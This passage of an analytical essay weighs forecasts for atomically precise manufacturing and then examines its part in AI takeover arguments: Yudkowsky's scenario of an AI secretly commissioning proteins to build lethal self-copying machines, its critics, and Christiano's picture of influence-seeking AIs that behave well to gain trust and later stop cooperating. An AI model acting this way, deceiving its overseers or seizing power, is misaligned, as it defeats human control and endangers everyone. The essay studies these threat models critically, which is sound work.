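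He gave complex APM about a 50% chance of being possible, and consequential APM a 5–25% chance. His forecast, however, concerns a wider category he called advanced nanotechnology, which covers any nanoscale technology with at least the manufacturing power of consequential APM, including designs that rely less on stiff parts. He put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible at 20–70%.

If atomically precise manufacturing is feasible, his median date for its arrival was 2110. He guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take more than 300 years, so his median date already depends on much faster progress.

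For arrival by 2040, Snodin added two cases together. He gave a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology would come by then without transformative AI coming first. For the case where AI does come first, he multiplied three guesses:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (advanced nanotechnology is feasible) × 40% (it then arrives by 2040) ≈ 3%

The total is 4–5%, a number Snodin called "very made up". *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (Hilton, 2022), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, later quoted the estimate.

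AI already accounts for about two-thirds of that total, and its share grows quickly as transformative AI becomes more likely. The table below keeps Snodin's other two guesses and scales down the contribution from the case without AI as that case becomes less likely.

| Transformative AI by 2040 | Nanotechnology after AI | Nanotechnology without AI | Total by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (Snodin) | 3.2% | 1–2% | 4–5% |
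| 50% | 10% | 0.6–1.2% | about 11% |
| 80% | 16% | 0.2–0.5% | about 16% |

The estimates in the higher rows are, if anything, too low, because if transformative AI arrived earlier, it would have more time before 2040, and the 40% should rise too. But even if transformative AI were certain, the other two guesses would limit the total to 20%. Anyone who uses Snodin's method today is mostly forecasting AI, then guessing what it could do for chemistry and engineering.

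One reader who knew *Nanosystems* in detail told Snodin that even a 1–2% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 was "astonishingly high", and put it below one in 10,000. The reader argued that no existing research programme would lead to the technology by then, and that neither profit nor an arms race gave anyone a reason to start one. The reader also doubted that machine learning would help much, since the structures are unlike anything in its training data. Snodin had treated the lack of a good refutation of Drexler as evidence for the idea, but the reader replied that scientists who decide it is unworkable have no reason to spend time publishing on it.

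Snodin accepted much of this but thought 99.99% confidence very hard to justify. In his main scenario for early arrival, an AI that falls short of transformative still greatly accelerates research. The reader's doubts about present-day programmes are convincing, but they apply mostly to the 1–2% and much less to the larger part of the estimate, in which transformative AI develops the technology.

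Snodin's figures also make the 2008 survey look pessimistic. Snodin gives a 70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible and, if it is, a median arrival date of 2110, which implies at most a 35% chance that it will exist by 2100. For the survey's 5% risk of extinction from nanotech weapons by then to be right, the technology would need at least a one-in-seven chance of killing everyone once it existed.

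### Why attention faded

In 2018, Umbrello and Baum wrote that most of the literature on APM's effects was more than ten years old. They attributed this to nanotechnology researchers turning to more modest goals that they could reach soon, and to some ethicists arguing that speculation about APM drew attention away from existing nanotechnology. Beckstead similarly noted in his 2015 report that people who study responsible innovation treated the dispute between Drexler and Smalley as a cautionary tale about dwelling on the distant future.

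Few people were ever paid to work on the subject. The Foresight Institute had revenue of about $814,000 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015, but no programme aimed at APM. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) argues that the writing on risk had become disconnected from laboratory work, concentrated on extreme outcomes, and had almost no influence on what researchers built.

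Much of the remaining interest then shifted to AI. In 2022, 80,000 Hours labelled APM "Potentially top depending on fit", meaning that it might be the best problem for some people to work on. By December 2025 the label was "Sometimes recommended". The supporting arguments had hardly changed, so the demotion seems to reflect the organisation's other priorities more than anything it had learned about APM.

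80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes a reorganisation around artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across most fields, which the organisation thought might arrive by 2030. When Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduced the main list in January, APM was not among its nine headings, and it was still absent in March. By then, 80,000 Hours had stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI. Its main list does include the danger that people will use AI to create catastrophic new weapons, which covers part of the earlier concern about APM.

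One argument for this shift is that if APM is most likely to arrive after transformative AI, plans made now may be useless by the time anyone needs them. Hilton raised this doubt in his profile, and Snodin largely shared it. A higher chance of transformative AI therefore makes APM more likely by 2040 but makes early work on it less valuable.

### Is it safe to wait?

Those who would postpone work on APM also expect plenty of warning. The people Beckstead interviewed thought that dangerous capabilities were extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a government developed them in secret. Snodin expected companies and universities to work visibly on APM for many years, much as they have on AI.

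He still wanted two or three people to spend at least half their time on the subject within three years. He argued that some of the work has to happen in order, because newcomers need time to learn the field and later research builds on earlier concepts. This is a modest request, and it fits the case for waiting better than complete neglect does, because a warning is useful only if somebody is watching for it. According to Hilton's profile, about one person was working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022.

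Snodin also worried that talk of APM's power could attract money and speed up its development, and that talk of its military uses could steer that development in a dangerous direction. Because the field was so small, he thought a little attention might make a noticeable difference. This is a good reason not to advertise weapons, but a weaker one for silence about the whole technology, which Drexler has promoted in popular books since 1986 and CBN Nano Technologies now pursues in published papers. Outsiders also need to discuss the subject openly to judge how close the technology is.

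CBN's experiments in 2025 and 2026 are a fair test of the warning system. Hilton gave the formation of commercial research groups as an example of a warning sign, but that had already happened when he wrote. Snodin had already named the project at Canadian Bank Note, CBN's backer, as one of two that probably received most of the relevant funding. He didn't consider scanning-probe microscopes the most promising approach, but he thought quick progress with them was perhaps the most likely way for the engineering to turn out far easier than it looked.

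The experiments are a sign of progress on the chemistry. Snodin said in 2022 that the ability to manipulate atoms with these microscopes had barely improved since IBM first demonstrated this in 1989, but that is no longer true. Blue and colleagues write that their method brings closer nanotechnologies that people had considered infeasible. There may also be more money in the early steps than Snodin expected, since Cowie and colleagues mention molecular electronics and quantum devices among the possible uses.

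None of this brings a weapon noticeably closer. The routes to catastrophe depend on large output and factories that copy themselves, while CBN has placed a few atoms at a time with tools made by ordinary chemistry. Shvydun and colleagues consider scaling up a huge barrier, and the experiments have not addressed it. More worrying signs would be a tool that reloads itself, thousands of tools working at once, or a machine part made by mechanosynthesis. For now, the results justify paying a few competent people to watch for those developments, but give little reason to move many people away from work on AI or pandemics.

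## Its part in arguments about AI takeover

Nanotechnology reached the AI safety literature largely through one example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to show how an AI that exists only on computers could gain physical power without its own factories. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he imagined the AI designing proteins and ordering them from people who don't know what they are making. The proteins act as crude machinery, which builds better machinery, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

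Yudkowsky called the result "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to act on the world at large scale without waiting for human industry. He guessed that the process might take a week once the AI could work out how proteins fold. A mind running a million times faster than ours would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in that week. He presented the scenario as his own invention and expected a smarter mind to find a better route.

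*AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by MIRI's Yudkowsky, contains a shorter version of the story. It ends with "diamondoid bacteria", self-copying machines that live on sunlight and air, killing everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, but that this objection had become less common since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AI has overcome that obstacle, but building such machines would mean overcoming many others.

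These "bacteria" are much closer to the free-living replicators of *Engines of Creation* than to a nanofactory. Drexler's later reassurance about grey goo, which was mainly that no sensible manufacturer would want such a machine, does not apply here because the AI in the story wants one.

### What the example is meant to show

Yudkowsky calls the nanotechnology story a "lower-bound model" of what a superintelligence could do. He argues that a superintelligence could do at least as well as this plan, though it might choose a different one. Similarly, a chess amateur who finds a forced win can conclude that a grandmaster would win from the same position, perhaps by different moves. But if the nanotechnology plan fails at some step, it no longer sets a lower bound.

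Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the bound in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start with algae, which are solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day. They then argue that engineers should be able to do much better than evolution, which can only make small changes that are each immediately useful. To estimate how much better, they rely on *Nanosystems*, whose calculations they describe as deliberately conservative. For example, Drexler analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 these were easier to analyse than electronic ones.

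All of this concerns what physics allows, not how long an AI would need to develop the technology or how many experiments it would have to run. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap, but their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could do it because the problem is mostly one of thinking.

The 2008 chapter also gives a different reason for assuming that an AI would have enormous power. Yudkowsky wrote that if an AI would hurt people once it had magic, its design is wrong whether or not it ever gets magic. This is sensible engineering, like testing a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry. But anyone estimating the chance of a takeover needs evidence that nanotechnology would be easy, because assuming so raises the estimate.

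*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology as a measure of an AI's ability. Yudkowsky argues that developers couldn't teach an AI to build it through a million failed attempts, because each attempt would be too expensive. The AI would have to learn on cheaper and safer tasks, and both its skill and its good behaviour would have to carry over to the dangerous one. This argument would hold even if APM proved impossible, since any comparably difficult engineering task could replace it as the example.

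### Titotal's critique

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal looked for the research behind "diamondoid bacteria". Yudkowsky seemed to have coined the phrase about two years earlier, but there was a real research programme on building diamond-like solids by mechanosynthesis. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who later co-authored CBN's papers, had started it in the early 2000s as the Nanofactory Collaboration. They planned to have many tools building complex structures in parallel by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

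As far as titotal could find, the collaboration's own list of publications contained only theory and simulation. One paper modelled a germanium-tipped tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In the simulations, the tool failed four times out of five, because ripping the carbon off again as the tool pulled away took less energy than leaving it behind. A later paper, with a more advanced simulation, reported success every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

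Philip Moriarty, who had led the collaboration's only experimental team, told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images. On silicon, researchers can often restore a damaged microscope tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so his group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The group switched to silicon and did much better. He said that we are "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario.

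In 2023, titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace of progress, if they were possible at all. AI might speed up the work, but titotal doubted that calculations could replace experiments. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for all but the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations, and even these can take a supercomputer weeks. Someone then has to prepare samples, maintain the equipment and work out why experiments fail.

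An AI working in secret would also have to work at the speed of the people in laboratories it relied on, or wait for people to build an automated laboratory, which titotal thought would probably take more than a few years. Either way, people would have a good chance of catching it.

Titotal also pointed to the field's record of forecasts. In 1999, Yudkowsky had expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest.

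### What the new experiments change

CBN's results have made much of titotal's account of the laboratory work out of date. Titotal wrote that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. CBN has now done it many times, also with a germanium-based tool, though on silicon instead of diamond. Moriarty had told titotal that routinely picking up an atom and putting it down was much harder than sliding it about. CBN now has one tool that removes silicon atoms and another that deposits carbon. The problems on titotal's longer list remain unsolved, including how a self-sufficient machine would get its energy and how to stop tools from sticking to one another.

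The same experiments favour titotal's position on calculation, because CBN learned from the tests themselves, rather than from its computed bond strengths, that the carbon usually stays on the silicon.

Progress was also slow. Moriarty was already criticising the carbon-placing tool in 2004, 22 years before CBN reported doing something similar. But few people worked on the problem and they had little money, so the delay is a poor measure of how long a large effort would take, let alone one run by AIs.

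One commenter thought titotal had answered the wrong question, and that the important one was whether a million superintelligences could build such machines within a few years, regardless of what human scientists could do. The commenter put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory-like technology at about 50%, or only 5% if it had to be diamond-like, but admitted that these numbers were guesses.

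Titotal agreed that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is very likely possible, but didn't believe that even a million superintelligences could invent it in a year with the resources available on Earth. The two were fairly close on the physics, but disagreed about how much experimental work the invention would require and how fast anyone could do it.

### From "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded"

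Yudkowsky endorsed the commenter's reply and added that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond mechanically. Titotal objected that ordinary bacteria are also full of covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, so the new name doesn't distinguish the proposed bacteria from ordinary ones.

That is a fair complaint about wording, but the idea behind the name is clear enough. Covalent bonds link the atoms along a protein's chain, while forces at least ten times weaker hold the folded chain in shape. Yudkowsky has in mind machines with strong bonds throughout. Titotal's more substantial objection is that strong bonds can be a hindrance in machinery that has to pick things up and let them go.

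In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the blogger bhauth replied to a comment in which Yudkowsky argued that flesh is weaker than diamond because of the way evolution searches. According to bhauth, Yudkowsky had confused the strength of chemical bonds with the strength of objects. Large objects usually fail because cracks spread through them, so real diamond falls far short of its theoretical strength. Carbon fibre is stronger and more reliable than manufactured diamond film. Evolution has found strong materials where they were useful, such as spider silk, which can be stronger than steel of the same thickness.

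Yudkowsky had also suggested that enzymes could probably make diamond if evolution had found the right combination. Bhauth called this "very wrong". Growing diamond requires highly reactive intermediates, which enzymes can't stabilise. The hardest step is bonding a fourth carbon to an atom that already has three, and every atom inside a diamond has four carbon neighbours. One reader with a background in biochemistry at first thought enzymes might manage it, but came to agree with bhauth that it would be very hard.

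The argument about strength matters little for takeover because, as another reader pointed out, people can already make very strong materials and this doesn't let them kill everyone. The argument about enzymes matters more, since Yudkowsky's story begins with proteins in water and has to end with a quite different kind of machine.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that proteins already help to build things that aren't protein, such as bone and wood. They think it almost certain that proteins could also build tiny arms for positioning atoms, which evolution would have missed because a partly formed arm is useless. This may work for some strong materials, but bhauth's chemical arguments suggest that diamond is unlikely to be one of them. CBN added carbon to carbon using the kind of highly reactive fragment that bhauth describes, but in a vacuum chamber at 4 K. The supplement offers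 no design for getting from wet machinery to dry, the same step that worried Richard Jones.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Drexler is more hopeful about the soft route. His version starts with designing proteins, which was very difficult for some forty years. According to *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies*, AlphaFold and newer AI systems that generate protein designs have removed this obstacle. He still describes a long chain of remaining developments, in which engineers would have to design whole systems of proteins, then several more generations of materials and devices.

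Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck and the speed of development to depend on AI, while titotal expects laboratory work to be the bottleneck. If Drexler is right, better AI shortens every stage. If titotal is right, much of the time spent waiting on laboratory work would remain.

In another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some waiting is unavoidable. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel by horse and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because the time in the shop stays the same.

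They argue, however, that a very intelligent AI could also reduce the time spent on physical experiments. It could learn more from old data, run many quick, rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its guesses is correct. Their main example is Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers didn't test it on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the eclipse.

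Einstein's success is a poor guide to this problem because he was looking for a theory, and chemistry has had its underlying theory for about a century. Chemists lack the ability to calculate that theory's consequences for large systems, and they often don't know exactly how the atoms in their own equipment are arranged.

AlphaFold is a better precedent for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since it often predicts in minutes protein structures that used to take months to determine in a laboratory, and it does so without solving the equations exactly. But it learned from a huge public archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable archive, and CBN's published success rates come from only several hundred trials.

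AI could help collect such data. In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* described a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that moves single molecules with a microscope tip. One program finds the molecules on a copper surface. Another learns by trial and error which current, voltage and speed will push them into place without damaging the tip. In 25 hours and about 900 attempts, the system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb pattern, and measurements showed that electrons in the pattern behaved as they do in graphene.

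This usefully automates tedious work, but it is still slow. At the same rate, arranging a million molecules would take 77 years. The system also slides molecules across a surface rather than bonding them into a solid, and a person still has to step in when the tip needs repair. An AI could run thousands of microscopes at once, but someone would have to build them, and that would be hard to hide.

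Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long the whole job would take. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as expecting technologies such as molecular nanotechnology "a year or two" after superhuman AIs take over invention. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs will improve very quickly once they do all AI research, but points out that forecasters have thought much harder about how capable AIs will become than about how difficult particular technologies are to build.

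Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, specifying how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they can use, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. Until someone makes such an estimate, Yudkowsky's one-week timescale and titotal's much longer one are both guesses. The week looks much less likely, because it leaves almost no time for failed experiments.

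### Takeover without nanotechnology

Even Yudkowsky and Soares say that the risk of takeover doesn't depend on APM. In their book's takeover story, they deliberately give the AI no general ability to do APM. The supplement says that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument", although they still expect a superintelligence to develop something at least as powerful.

Other writers had left nanotechnology out of their arguments long before. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways people could lose control to AI systems they have chosen to use. In one, AI becomes very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People see that something is wrong, but the systems have become too complicated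 to correct, and there may be no clear moment when control is lost.

In the other scenario, training produces some AIs that seek influence. They behave well because good behavior earns them more trust. Eventually so much of society runs on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, the AIs stop cooperating, and a general's orders have no effect. These AIs don't need to invent a new kind of factory, because they already run the existing ones. However, Christiano says that if AI progress were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the familiar picture of a sudden takeover.

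Nanotechnology would make a hostile AI independent of people earlier. As one reader of bhauth's post argued, an AI can't safely turn on people while it still needs them to keep its computers running, and making AI chips currently takes a global economy. Nanotechnology could replace that economy quickly and perhaps in secret. Without it, the AI would have to wait until robots could run the mines, power stations and chip factories. That would take longer and be much more visible, although people might welcome the robots and see no reason to worry.

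The dispute over atomically precise manufacturing affects how much warning people could expect of an AI takeover. AI that reliably tries to do what its users intend would help against both a sudden takeover and a gradual one, so one reader's argument that measures against the two hardly overlap seems too strong. But regulators who plan to correct mistakes as they appear are relying on any takeover being gradual.

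Some people also expect AIs to build nanotechnology only after they have gained power. The commenter who debated titotal thought this quite possible, and added that if nanotechnology took ten years or more, superintelligences would probably have better ways of taking over. Titotal answered that nanotechnology would then be irrelevant to whether an AI could defeat humanity. This possibility also complicates Snodin's forecast, in which most of the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 comes from transformative AI arriving first. In some of those futures, people would already have lost control by the time anyone built a nanofactory.
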